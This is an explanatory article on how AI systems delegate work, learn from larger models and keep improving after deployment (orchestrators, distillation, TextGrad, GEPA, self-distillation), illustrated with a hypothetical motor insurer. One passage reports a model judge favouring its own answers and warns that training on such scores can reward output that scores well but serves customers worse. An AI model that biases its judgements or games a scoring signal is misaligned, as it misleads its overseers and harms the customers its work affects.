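An orchestrator is a model trained to decide which other model or tool handles each step of a task. It has to weigh the price of each model against the cost of its errors. In the made-up example of the motor insurer, the leading model costs 30p per claim and gets 97 in 100 right, the cheap one costs 3p and gets 92 right, and each error costs £8.

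Suppose the insurer sends a fifth of its claims to the leading model and the rest to the cheap one. The average price falls to 8.4p per claim. If it picks that fifth at random, it gets 93 claims in 100 right and the full cost is 64p per claim, compared with 54p for using the leading model for everything. But if the fifth contains every claim that the leading model would get right and the cheap one would get wrong, accuracy stays at 97 in 100 and the full cost is only 32p. So nearly all the value of splitting the claims comes from recognising which ones need the leading model.

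*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that existing models delegate badly when they are simply given a list of other models and told to choose sensibly. GPT-5 passed most of its work to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, even when that hurt the result. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, sent far too much to GPT-5. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, then trained Qwen3-8B to choose better. They included Choi and Ximing Lu, who is now on Noeri's founding team.

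### How an orchestrator learns

The training starts with tasks that have known answers. Su and colleagues used a large model to invent a database for each of ten fields, tools for using it, and tasks to carry out. Each task came with a correct list of actions. The researchers threw out tasks whose correct actions produced an error, tasks that other models failed eight times in a row, and tasks that needed no action. They combined the rest with an existing set of reasoning questions.

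The orchestrator works through a task in a loop of up to 50 turns. It has a list of tools with short descriptions, including other language models. At each turn it reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result. The researchers varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so that the model had to compare them each time and couldn't memorise that one tool was best.

The orchestrator attempts each task several times, and the training program scores every attempt:

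*score = (a × correctness) + (b × cheapness) + (c × speed) + (d × use of preferred tools), if the answer is right*

*score = 0, if the answer is wrong*

The letters are weights between 0 and 1 that express what the user cares about, and each tool has its own version of *d*. A hospital that wanted to keep its searches private could give a high weight to a tool that searches its own files. Correctness is 1 or 0. The program rescales the other quantities so that the best attempt in the batch gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

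*rescaled value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)*

For cheapness, the value is minus the cost in dollars, so the cheapest attempt gets 1.

Suppose the insurer sets *a* to 1, *b* to 0.5 and the rest to 0, and the orchestrator tries the same claim four times. Three attempts are right, at costs of 2p, 6p and 10p, and one is wrong at a cost of 2p. The right ones score 1.5, 1.25 and 1, and the wrong one scores 0, however cheap it was. The program then compares each attempt with the group:

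*advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

The advantages are about +1.0, +0.5, +0.1 and −1.6. The update makes the choices behind the 2p success much more likely, barely changes the chance of the 10p success and makes the choices behind the failure much less likely. A limit on the size of each update stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

The weights are easy to get wrong. With *b* at 0.5, always using the cheap model would score 0.92 × 1.5 = 1.38 on average, while always using the leading model would score 0.97. Training would therefore favour the cheap model, although it costs the insurer more once errors are counted. In this simple case, training would favour the leading model only if *b* were below about 0.05. The insurer therefore needs to know what its errors cost before it can train a system to save money.

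### What the orchestrator achieved

Su and colleagues tested their 8-billion-weight orchestrator on three public benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic subjects, and FRAMES has factual questions that require several sources. τ²-Bench tests whether an agent calls the right software functions while helping a simulated customer. Cost and time are averages per question over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

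| System | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (US cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained orchestrator, with tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Same small model before this training, with tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 with tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |

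The saving is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. The orchestrator beat GPT-5 with basic tools by only two or three points on each benchmark, but it cost less than a third as much and took less than half the time. The lead on τ²-Bench is also doubtful. OpenAI had reported 84.2 per cent for GPT-5, which is higher than the orchestrator's score, but the researchers set the test up differently and measured only 77.7.

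Most of the small model's ability came from the models it could call. With only basic tools such as search and a code interpreter, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. Access to larger models raised this to 30.6 per cent, and training added another 6.5 points while cutting the cost by two-thirds. One of those larger models was GPT-5, which the orchestrator called in about 40 per cent of its steps on τ²-Bench. This is good evidence that a company can reduce its use of a leading model, but not that it can stop using one altogether.

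In a further test, the researchers replaced the language models with ones the orchestrator had not used in training, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and left out GPT-5. The orchestrator's score fell only slightly on FRAMES, to 73.8, but dropped to 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam and 48.8 on τ²-Bench, and the cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still did better than GPT-5 did when managing the same replacements, at less than half the cost. The orchestrator could therefore still choose well among unfamiliar models, but it couldn't make up for weaker ones.

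GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these figures don't show how the orchestrator would compare with the best general models today. A newer general model would score higher, but the orchestrator could call that model too. The method may therefore remain useful after this result is out of date, as long as models continue to differ widely in price.

### Training only the planner

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AgentFlow. The researchers again included Choi, along with Pan Lu, another member of Noeri's founding team. AgentFlow divides the work among four copies of a model with 7 billion weights instead of calling larger models. A planner chooses the next step, an executor carries it out, a verifier checks whether the system has enough to answer, and a generator writes the answer.

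Li and colleagues trained only the planner, using reinforcement learning. The system attempted each question eight times, and every planning step in an attempt got the same score, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if wrong. This scoring is crude because a useless search that came before a right answer gets as much credit as the search that found it. But over many attempts, useless steps also appear in failed attempts, so training comes to favour the useful ones.

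The researchers compared AgentFlow with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model which they estimate has roughly 200 billion weights, on ten benchmarks. After training, AgentFlow averaged 57.3 per cent on four fact-search tests, against 49.1 for GPT-4o. It scored 51.5 against 35.1 in mathematics, 63.5 against 45.5 in science and medicine, and 33.1 against 17.3 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks.

This comparison favours AgentFlow, which could search the web and run code, while GPT-4o had no tools. GPT-4o was also well behind the best models by October 2025, when the paper came out. Some of the tests are small, too. The AIME 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so AgentFlow's score of 40 per cent and GPT-4o's 13 per cent amount to 12 and 4 right answers.

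A fairer test used GPT-4o as AgentFlow's planner and left everything else the same. Across six of the benchmarks, this raised the average score by 5.8 points compared with the untrained small planner. Training the small planner raised it by 17.2 points, so the trained small model did better than GPT-4o with the same tools.

The planner also learned to choose tools to suit the kind of question. On medical exam questions, Google searches fell from 66 per cent of its tool calls to 11 per cent, and the planner used Wikipedia and specific web pages instead. On general-knowledge questions, it used Google more. An insurer's planner might similarly learn to open the garage's invoice first for a windscreen claim and the police report first for a theft.

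### Learning from a larger model

The most useful recent evidence comes from hospital records and includes much newer general models. In *ClinSeekAgent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches a patient's electronic record with database queries. They then used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, worked through 3,000 training questions, and the researchers fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion weights to imitate its recorded reasoning and searches.

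The test had 500 new questions from the same benchmark, 100 for each of five tasks. A typical question asks for a list, such as the procedures a patient needs, using only records from before a cut-off date. The score, called F1, drops if the model leaves out a correct item or adds a wrong one:

*F1 = 2 × correct items listed ÷ (items listed + items in the true answer)*

If the true answer has four procedures and the model lists five, of which three are correct, its F1 is 6 ÷ 9, or 67 per cent.

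| Model | Average | Diagnoses | Lab tests | Microbiology | Procedures | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the teacher | 38.8 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 31.1 | 45.5 | 27.3 |
| Fine-tuned 35-billion-weight model | 35.6 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6 | 48.0 | 44.5 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen model with 397 billion weights | 28.1 | 38.4 | 30.9 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 23.7 |
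| 35-billion-weight model before fine-tuning | 19.5 | 28.4 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 17.9 | 15.1 |

The fine-tuned model beat every open-weight model in the test, including one about eleven times its size, and it beat Claude Opus 5 on average. It did not beat its teacher model, which is hard to do through imitation because the student is trained only on the teacher's searches and gets no reward for finding a better way to search.

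Claude Opus 5 was better at diagnoses and lab tests, and its average was lower mainly because it did so badly on procedures. General medical knowledge probably helps more with a diagnosis, while the list of procedures may depend more on how hospitals record them. The fine-tuned model could learn those recording habits from the thousands of examples it had seen from the same benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 had no such practice. This makes the comparison unfair as a test of general ability, but it's close to the choice a company faces. The insurer wants a model that applies its own rule on old chips, and it has the records to train one.

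Wu and colleagues also looked at what the small model had learned. Before fine-tuning, it wrote complex database queries for fewer than 1 per cent of questions and read discharge or imaging notes for 12 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 53 and 74 per cent. So it seems to have learned a way of searching as well as the form of the answers.

Distillation doesn't always work this well. In the AgentFlow research, Li and colleagues also tried training their planner to imitate GPT-4o, and the system's average score fell by 19 points. They attribute the drop to imitation rewarding a model for matching the teacher's words whether or not the task succeeds, so the model doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. The hospital model was larger, learned from a much stronger teacher and faced test questions very similar to its training questions, any of which could explain the difference. An insurer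 that tried distillation would first have to check that its supplier's terms allowed it to train on the outputs, then test the result on its own claims.

The low running cost is easier to predict. The 35-billion-weight model takes up about 70 gigabytes and uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each piece of text. It should therefore be far cheaper to run than a leading model, though a hospital's cost per question would depend on how busy it keeps the machine.

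General models also gained from the search method. On a separate benchmark of text records, Wu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 either a prepared extract of the record or the tools to search it. Without any training, the model scored 61.7 with the extract and 63.9 with the search tools. Putting as much of the record as would fit into the request helped less. The insurer could improve a rented model in the same way, by letting it look up one document, read it and then decide what to look up next.

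### When general models beat clinical tools

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, however, reports that general models did better than specialised products on several medical benchmarks in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Vishwanath and colleagues. The study compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

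These products are very different from a small model trained on one organisation's records. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are finished services that answer doctors' questions across the whole of medicine. They draw on published evidence, which is the kind of material that general models also learn from. The hospital-record agent had a fixed set of tasks, a database to search and thousands of worked examples.

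The study is also a poor test of small models against large ones. The headline of Dennstädt's article in *Medicine* describes the clinical tools as small language models, but TechTarget describes them as based on large ones. A tool like this may contain a large model, so a loss could be due to its search software, its instructions or the model.

The makers of the tools disputed the result. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, quotes a statement from UpToDate complaining of a "limited, non-reproducible sample" and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for judging answers. For one set of clinical questions, the researchers had published their marking guide and some samples but not the full set. UpToDate has an obvious interest in criticising the test, but outsiders can't repeat it without all the questions.

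Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result with newer models. They had 149 practising doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The doctors judged questions from their own specialty and did not know which system had written each answer. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

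Many of these comparisons were ties. Doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45 per cent of cases, less accurate in 15 per cent and equally accurate in 40 per cent. They tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5's were usually shorter than OpenEvidence's. But length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over the other two, whose answers were about as long as its own.

A more serious worry is that the main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, so they were the kind the product was tuned for. The company also sent out the surveys, and about half the doctors had accounts with it. OpenEvidence's lead shrank but didn't disappear among doctors without accounts and on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, where it was +14 on accuracy.

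Both results could be right, because they concern different versions of the general models, and a system can do worse on a benchmark but give answers that doctors prefer at work. For a company that wants to serve those doctors, what specialists prefer on real questions seems the better guide, provided someone else also checks that the answers are correct. A test on the insurer's own claims should matter more to it than either result.

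Exam-style tests of models whose size is known give mixed results. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions, included MedGemma, a family of open-weight models that Google adapted for medicine. The MedGemma version with 27 billion weights beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, but scored below several other large models. Medical training can make up for some of the difference in size, but it doesn't seem to make up for all of it on questions this broad.

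### Which tasks suit a specialised system

Small models benefit from a narrow range of work because they have less to learn. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that sorted patients' online requests for a hospital. After training on the hospital's own data, it did better than two language models of about 7 billion weights that had no such training. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, and the two larger models were far from the best available. Still, a company that only needs to sort messages into a few categories may not need a large language model.

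One of the losing models, HuatuoGPT-II, had been adapted for medicine, which gave it extensive knowledge of drugs and diseases but not of how this hospital sorted its requests. That helps explain why the clinical tools had mixed results while training on records worked well. General models already contain much of a field's published knowledge, so a specialised system gains more from private data, which the general models' developers have never seen.

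Developers of general models can also build specialised ones. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports that it used 31 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on genomics work. OpenAI offers it to approved organisations around the world (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). A research team could therefore rent a specialised model, but OpenAI has much less reason to make one that applies a single insurer's rule on old chips.

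Checkable answers matter because the training depends on the score. A program can compare a database with the correct result, and the insurer can compare an estimate with the garage's final bill. A letter that refuses a claim is harder to score. The insurer could use another model to judge the letters, but Feng and colleagues found that model judges were unreliable on open medical answers. The judges' rankings generally matched the doctors' on which system was best but differed on the others, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. An insurer that trained its system on such a judge's scores might get letters that scored well but served customers less well.

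High volume matters because someone has to be paid to look after the system. At a saving of 26p a claim, the insurer would need about 385,000 claims a year, or 7,400 a week, to cover one engineer at £100,000 a year. At its actual 3,000 a week, it would lose about £59,000 a year. Noeri's fee and the amount of supervision its system needs therefore matter as much as any benchmark score.

The insurer's ordinary windscreen claims are narrow, easy to check and dependent on private rules, so they are a good candidate for a small specialised system if there are enough of them. A claim for a vintage car that caught fire on a ferry has none of these advantages, and the best general model would probably handle it better. An orchestrator could send each claim to the appropriate model, and the insurer would then own the specialised system and rent the general one.

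## How an AI system can keep improving after deployment

Noeri has not published an algorithm for its product. Members of its founding team have published methods for several of the changes it proposes, from rewriting instructions to updating a model's weights. These papers show how such a system could work, but not which methods Noeri sells.

Noeri's "Evolve" research theme, the one closest to continual learning, includes "learning at test time and from rich feedback", which closely matches the subjects of two papers by Jonas Hübotter, a member of its founding team. Noeri says on its homepage that it runs every experiment "in production". That could mean trying changes on customers' live work or, much more safely, running a trial version alongside the live one.

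### One failed claim

Suppose the motor insurer receives a windscreen claim. The new glass costs £420 and the customer's excess is £100. The garage has already collected the £100, so it invoices the insurer for £320. The AI subtracts the excess again and proposes to pay £220. An adjuster changes the amount to £320 and adds the note "excess already paid to garage".

To learn much from this, the insurer should keep the documents, the instructions in force that day, each tool call and its result, the model version, and the adjuster's note, as well as the two amounts. Using only £220 and £320, the software could detect that the payment was wrong, but not whether the agent had misread the invoice, misunderstood the policy or miscalculated.

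The software then looks for similar cases. Say it finds 12 claims from the past month in which the agent subtracted the excess twice, and the garage had marked the excess as paid in all of them. A language model reads the records and drafts two possible rules. Under the first, the agent pays whatever total the invoice shows. Under the second, it checks whether the customer has already paid the excess, and subtracts it only if they haven't.

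The software tries both rules on the 12 failed claims and on 200 claims the agent got right. Paying the invoice total fixes all 12 but breaks 30 of the others, because many garages list the full price and leave the insurer to deduct the excess. Checking for payment fixes 11 and breaks none. The system proposes that rule, with the test results and an explanation, and a person accepts or rejects it.

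These figures are made up, and Noeri may do this differently. But most published methods follow a similar loop of trying a task, finding out what went wrong, changing something and trying again. They differ mainly in what they change.

For this claim, a sentence of instructions is probably enough. If the agent often overlooked the line that shows the excess as paid, the insurer could add a tool that reads that line. The insurer could also send difficult invoices to a stronger model, as an orchestrator might learn to do, but that would cost more per claim. Training would make more sense if there were hundreds of such errors and nobody could state a rule that would prevent them.

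### Rewriting instructions and tools

Ordinary training measures a numerical error and calculates how much each weight contributed to it. TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul, Bianchi, Guestrin and colleagues introduced in 2024, does something similar with written criticism.

Suppose the insurer's workflow has one step that summarises the invoice and another that works out the payment. TextGrad would ask a language model to criticise the result, and the model might write that the payment is £100 too low because the workflow subtracted the excess twice. A further request asks how the summary should have been different, and the answer might be that it should have mentioned the customer's payment. The criticism has now travelled back to the step that caused the error. Another request uses it to revise that step's instructions:

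*new instructions = editing model (old instructions, criticism)*

TextGrad's rule for updating instructions has the same form as the update rule for weights, with criticism in place of the slope. A slope reliably shows which way to move a weight, at least for a very small step, but a criticism can be wrong. TextGrad therefore needs test examples to check that the new instructions are better.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to improve the instructions for GPT-3.5, a cheaper and weaker OpenAI model. After a few dozen training examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 78 to 92 per cent on a set of counting puzzles and from 73 to 81 per cent on school maths problems. Both models are now obsolete and the tasks were easy, but the gains are large for a method that changed none of GPT-3.5's weights, and an insurer could use it with a closed model.

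GEPA, a 2025 method by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, keeps several versions of an AI system's instructions. It picks a version, tries it on a few tasks and has a language model read the full record of the run, including error messages. The language model then writes a revised version, which GEPA keeps if it does better on those tasks.

GEPA chooses which version to revise next from those that are best on at least one test example, even if their average score is poor. For example, one set of instructions might be the only one that handles stolen caravans correctly. A method that kept only the version with the highest average score would discard it, while GEPA can build on it or merge it with a version that does better on windscreens.

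Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against others at the same task. On four kinds of task, Qwen3-8B averaged about 49 per cent at first, 51 after 24,000 attempts with GRPO, and 61 with GEPA's instructions. GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. GRPO might have caught up with more training, but few companies have tens of thousands of scored attempts at each job. The insurer's 7,800 corrections a year are spread over many kinds of claim, so a method that can learn from a handful of corrections would suit it.

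Written instructions can lose knowledge too. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, also from 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a system that repeatedly asked a model to rewrite its accumulated notes. At one point the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the system got 66.7 per cent of its tasks right. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the system scored without notes. They solved this by adding or editing separate entries and never rewriting the whole file. An insurer could likewise give every rule its own entry, with a date and the claims that led to it.

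Microsoft's *EvoLib* automates more of this. It turns past attempts into reusable skills and insights, then merges and reweights them as it works, without correct answers or outside feedback. That would help a company with few corrections. However, if every attempt contains the same mistake about the excess, it is hard to see how the system would detect it without an adjuster.

### Changing the weights for the work at hand

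The lightest way to change the weights is to train a low-rank add-on, which leaves the original model intact. The insurer can train an add-on overnight, test it against yesterday's and remove it if it does worse. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that such add-ons usually learned less than full training but also forgot less.

Test-time training updates a model's weights for a particular task, either shortly before the model starts it or while the model works on it. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, including Andreas Krause, who is now also at Noeri, described one version in *Learning on the Job* in 2025. Their system picks exercises relevant to the upcoming tasks from a large collection and tries to avoid ones that teach the same thing. It then trains the model on the chosen exercises with reinforcement learning.

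The training roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's first-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks, raising it by a factor of about 1.8 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 2.1 on CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts also rose, from 40 to 62 per cent in mathematics and from 28 to 43 per cent in programming, so the model could solve some problems it had usually failed even with several tries.

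An insurer might use this method after a hailstorm. Its software would find past hail claims with known outcomes, use them to train a temporary add-on to the model, and apply it to the 500 new claims. The insurer could then discard the add-on. Since each round starts from the original weights, the model keeps its older abilities but doesn't accumulate new ones, so a system that keeps improving has to retain some of what it learns from each round.

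### Learning from an explanation

The adjuster's note contains much more information than a score of zero. In GRPO, every token in a failed attempt gets the same penalty, including the tokens that correctly identified the customer and policy. If every attempt at a claim fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that claim.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use the explanation. Guestrin, Krause and Thomas Kleine Buening, all now at Noeri, took part in the research. The method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. One model plays two roles. As the student, it attempts the claim without help. As the teacher, it sees the adjuster's note and goes back over the student's attempt token by token, calculating how likely it would now be to write each one. Training moves the student's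 probabilities towards the teacher's:

*L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ stopgrad[ π_θ(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] )*

| Symbol | Meaning | In the windscreen claim |
|---|---|---|
| L | The quantity that training tries to reduce | The disagreement between student and teacher |
| θ | The model's weights | The same weights for both roles |
| x | The question | The claim and its documents |
| y | The student's attempt | The reasoning that ends in £220 |
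| t | A position in the attempt; Σₜ adds up all positions | The place where the amount appears, for example |
| y₁…yₜ₋₁ | Everything in the attempt before position t | "The insurer should pay" |
| f | The feedback | "Excess already paid to garage" |
| π_θ | The model's probabilities for each possible next token (the dot), given the text after the bar | The chances of "£220" and "£320" |
| KL | A measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another | Zero if student and teacher agree |
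| stopgrad | An instruction not to move the teacher towards the student | The note keeps its influence |

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it is:

*KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) × ln( p(i) ÷ q(i) )*

Suppose each amount is a single token. Without the note, the student gives £220 a probability of 0.8 and £320 a probability of 0.2. With the note, the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.36. If an update moved the student to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would fall to about 0.75. Where the attempt names the policyholder, the note makes no difference, so the student's and teacher's probabilities match and there is little for the update to change.

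After enough updates, the model should give the right amount for similar claims without seeing the note, because the lesson is now stored in its weights.

The teacher has to change more slowly than the student. When Hübotter and colleagues used the student's latest weights as the teacher, training eventually broke down and accuracy never rose above 36.1 per cent on their programming test. Accuracy reached 49.3 per cent when the teacher was a slow-moving average of the student's weights.

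That test used 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and the feedback included error messages. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 after GRPO and 48.8 after SDPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 40.5, but the comparison isn't fair because Qwen3-8B had practised on the same problems, using half of the tests later used to score it. This setup is closer to the insurer's situation than to a general test of programming skill.

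Hübotter and colleagues also trained two small models on science questions and tool use, then tested them on questions they had not practised. Answers were marked only as right or wrong, so the teacher saw one of the student's own successful attempts instead of an explanation. SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. The biggest gain was in chemistry, where SDPO raised one model from 23 to 80 per cent in five hours, compared with about 57 for GRPO. But GRPO did better in biology with both models, so an insurer should try both methods on its own claims.

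How much a model improves depends on the feedback it gets. On the programming problems, SDPO reached 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 with the model's own successful solutions alone, and 48.3 with both. This suggests that the insurer should keep both the corrected amount and the reason for the correction. If writing the reason takes 20 seconds and adjusters make 150 corrections a week, the notes would take 50 minutes a week in total, which seems like little time.

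Another model could write the explanation when an adjuster doesn't. *MulFeRL* (2026), by a different team, used GPT-4o to provide feedback when reimplementing SDPO for comparison. An insurer that did this would depend on the other model to understand the error, and misleading feedback could teach the student the wrong lesson.

### Are notes as good as training?

Hübotter and colleagues compared two ways of learning from feedback, training and stored notes, on programming problems that Qwen3-8B could rarely solve. The first updated the model's weights after each batch of 16 attempts. The second kept the weights frozen and included feedback from earlier attempts in each new request. As a baseline, they let the original model try repeatedly without feedback. Each approach had up to 2,750 attempts per problem.

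| Approach | 19 hard problems solved (%) | 9 very hard problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the weights | 78 | 53 |
| Keeping feedback as notes | 68 | 36 |
| Trying again without feedback | 72 | 42 |

The percentages are averages over repeated runs. Keeping notes did worse than starting afresh each time, perhaps because earlier feedback drew the model back to ideas that hadn't worked. The notes also filled the available space after roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts, and the system then had to drop the oldest ones, though an insurer would rarely need a thousand attempts at one claim. A system that organised its notes better might have closed the gap.

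Facts seem to be different. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training, using Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens. The original model got none of the questions right. After self-distillation, it got 89 per cent completely right, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But when the researchers gave the original model the correct article with each question, it scored 91 per cent without further training.

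They also asked indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. Self-distillation scored 98 per cent, fine-tuning scored 80, and the original model scored 100 when given the right article. So if the insurer's search reliably finds its rule on old chips, the model can look the rule up and the insurer can change it in a minute. Having the rule in the weights could help when a real search fetches the wrong passage, as it sometimes would.

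The two experiments suggest that training is most useful for skills, such as working through an unfamiliar invoice, and that lookup is most useful for facts and rules that change.

### Why new training erases old abilities

The same weights contribute to many abilities, so changing them to improve one can damage another. A toy model with two weights shows how this happens. It estimates a repair bill as:

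*bill = a × hours of labour + b × number of parts*

Both weights start at £50. The model estimates £100 for a job with one hour of labour and one part, which is correct. The insurer then trains the model on a new job with one hour of labour and no parts, which should cost £80. Training raises *a* to 80 but doesn't change *b*, because this job has no parts. The model's estimate for the new job is now correct, but its estimate for the old one has risen to £130.

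If the insurer had trained on both jobs together, the model could have learned £80 for labour and £20 for parts, which gets both right. Mixing old examples into new training is therefore the simplest protection against catastrophic forgetting. An insurer can do this with its own past claims, but usually not with everything an open-weight model learned before release, because the developer keeps the training data private.

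Computer scientist Richard Zemel told Columbia Engineering that fine-tuning, memory and retrieval all involve trade-offs, because a more adaptable system can be less stable. An insurer could prevent forgetting completely by never updating its model, but then the model wouldn't learn anything new.

Self-distillation reduces forgetting by training the model on its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy learning. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model imitate text written by others, including wording and habits unrelated to the task. When the model trains on its own attempts, the updates mostly adjust answers it was already fairly likely to give. Danqi Chen, now at Noeri, and colleagues also found in 2025 that on-policy data helps models retain what they know.

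### How much a model can keep

Shenfeld, Hübotter and colleagues used self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student, to teach models from worked examples. Only the teacher sees an expert's answer, and the student learns from the teacher's judgement of the student's attempts. The researchers checked that the teacher was good enough before relying on it. On a tool-use task, the model picked the right tool call 42 per cent of the time alone and 100 per cent with an expert's example. The teacher's behaviour also stayed closer to the original model's than an ordinary fine-tuned model's did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

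The main experiments compared self-distillation with three other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, on one of three skills: chemistry questions, choosing software tools, or medical reasoning. The first alternative was ordinary fine-tuning. The second added a repair stage after fine-tuning, in which the model practised general tasks with the original model as its teacher. The third, called DFT, reweighted the expert examples so that training on them was more like training on the model's own attempts.

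The researchers measured forgetting by averaging the model's scores on six older benchmarks, which covered commonsense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness, programming and instruction following. In the table, "kept" is this average after training on the skill to its left.

| Method | Chemistry (%) | Kept (%) | Tool use (%) | Kept (%) | Medicine (%) | Kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
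| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

The model learned each skill best with self-distillation and lost the least of its earlier ability. After chemistry training, its score on the older benchmarks had fallen by 12 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by one point with self-distillation.

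The loss was larger than average on IFEval, though, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format. The original model scored 74.3 per cent, compared with 35.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry and 66.8 after self-distillation. Even the 7.5-point loss from self-distillation would matter to an insurer whose agent must fill in forms exactly, however good the average looked. The insurer needs a separate test for each ability that its workflow depends on.

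The researchers then trained one model on all three skills in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next one began. With self-distillation, the model learned the later skills and largely kept the earlier ones. This experiment comes closest to what Noeri promises, although three skills is a small number for a business.

Insurers' records often contain a decision without the reasoning behind it. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, on medical examples without written reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its reasoning, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent. An insurer that used ordinary fine-tuning to train a reasoning model on thousands of payment decisions without the reasoning could therefore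 make the model worse.

Self-distillation needs a capable model, because a weak one can't make good use of the example. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation beat fine-tuning by about four points at 7 billion weights and about seven at 14 billion. This limits how small and cheap a specialised system that teaches itself can be. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long.

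The student also sometimes picked up odd habits from the teacher. For example, the teacher had been given a text, so the student would begin an answer with "Based on the text..." even when it had none. The researchers stopped this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training, which they describe as a workaround.

All of these experiments used examples of expert work, and the researchers left learning from noisy examples and user conversations for later. Adjusters' corrections fall somewhere between expert work and noisy examples. Most are probably right, but two adjusters may treat the same claim differently, and a tired one may approve a payment without checking it. The experiments also updated all of the model's weights, so the results might not carry over to the cheaper add-ons.

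### Cursor trains on its users' work

The AI coding tool Cursor shows that a company can train a model continually on live work. Its Composer model writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company blog post from March 2026, describes how Cursor trains Composer on what users do with the results.

Developers usually train coding models on artificial tasks in a simulated environment. Cursor can simulate a computer fairly accurately, but a programmer is much harder to simulate. Real users give vague instructions, change their minds and abandon work they don't like. Cursor trains on their reactions so that it doesn't have to guess what they would do.

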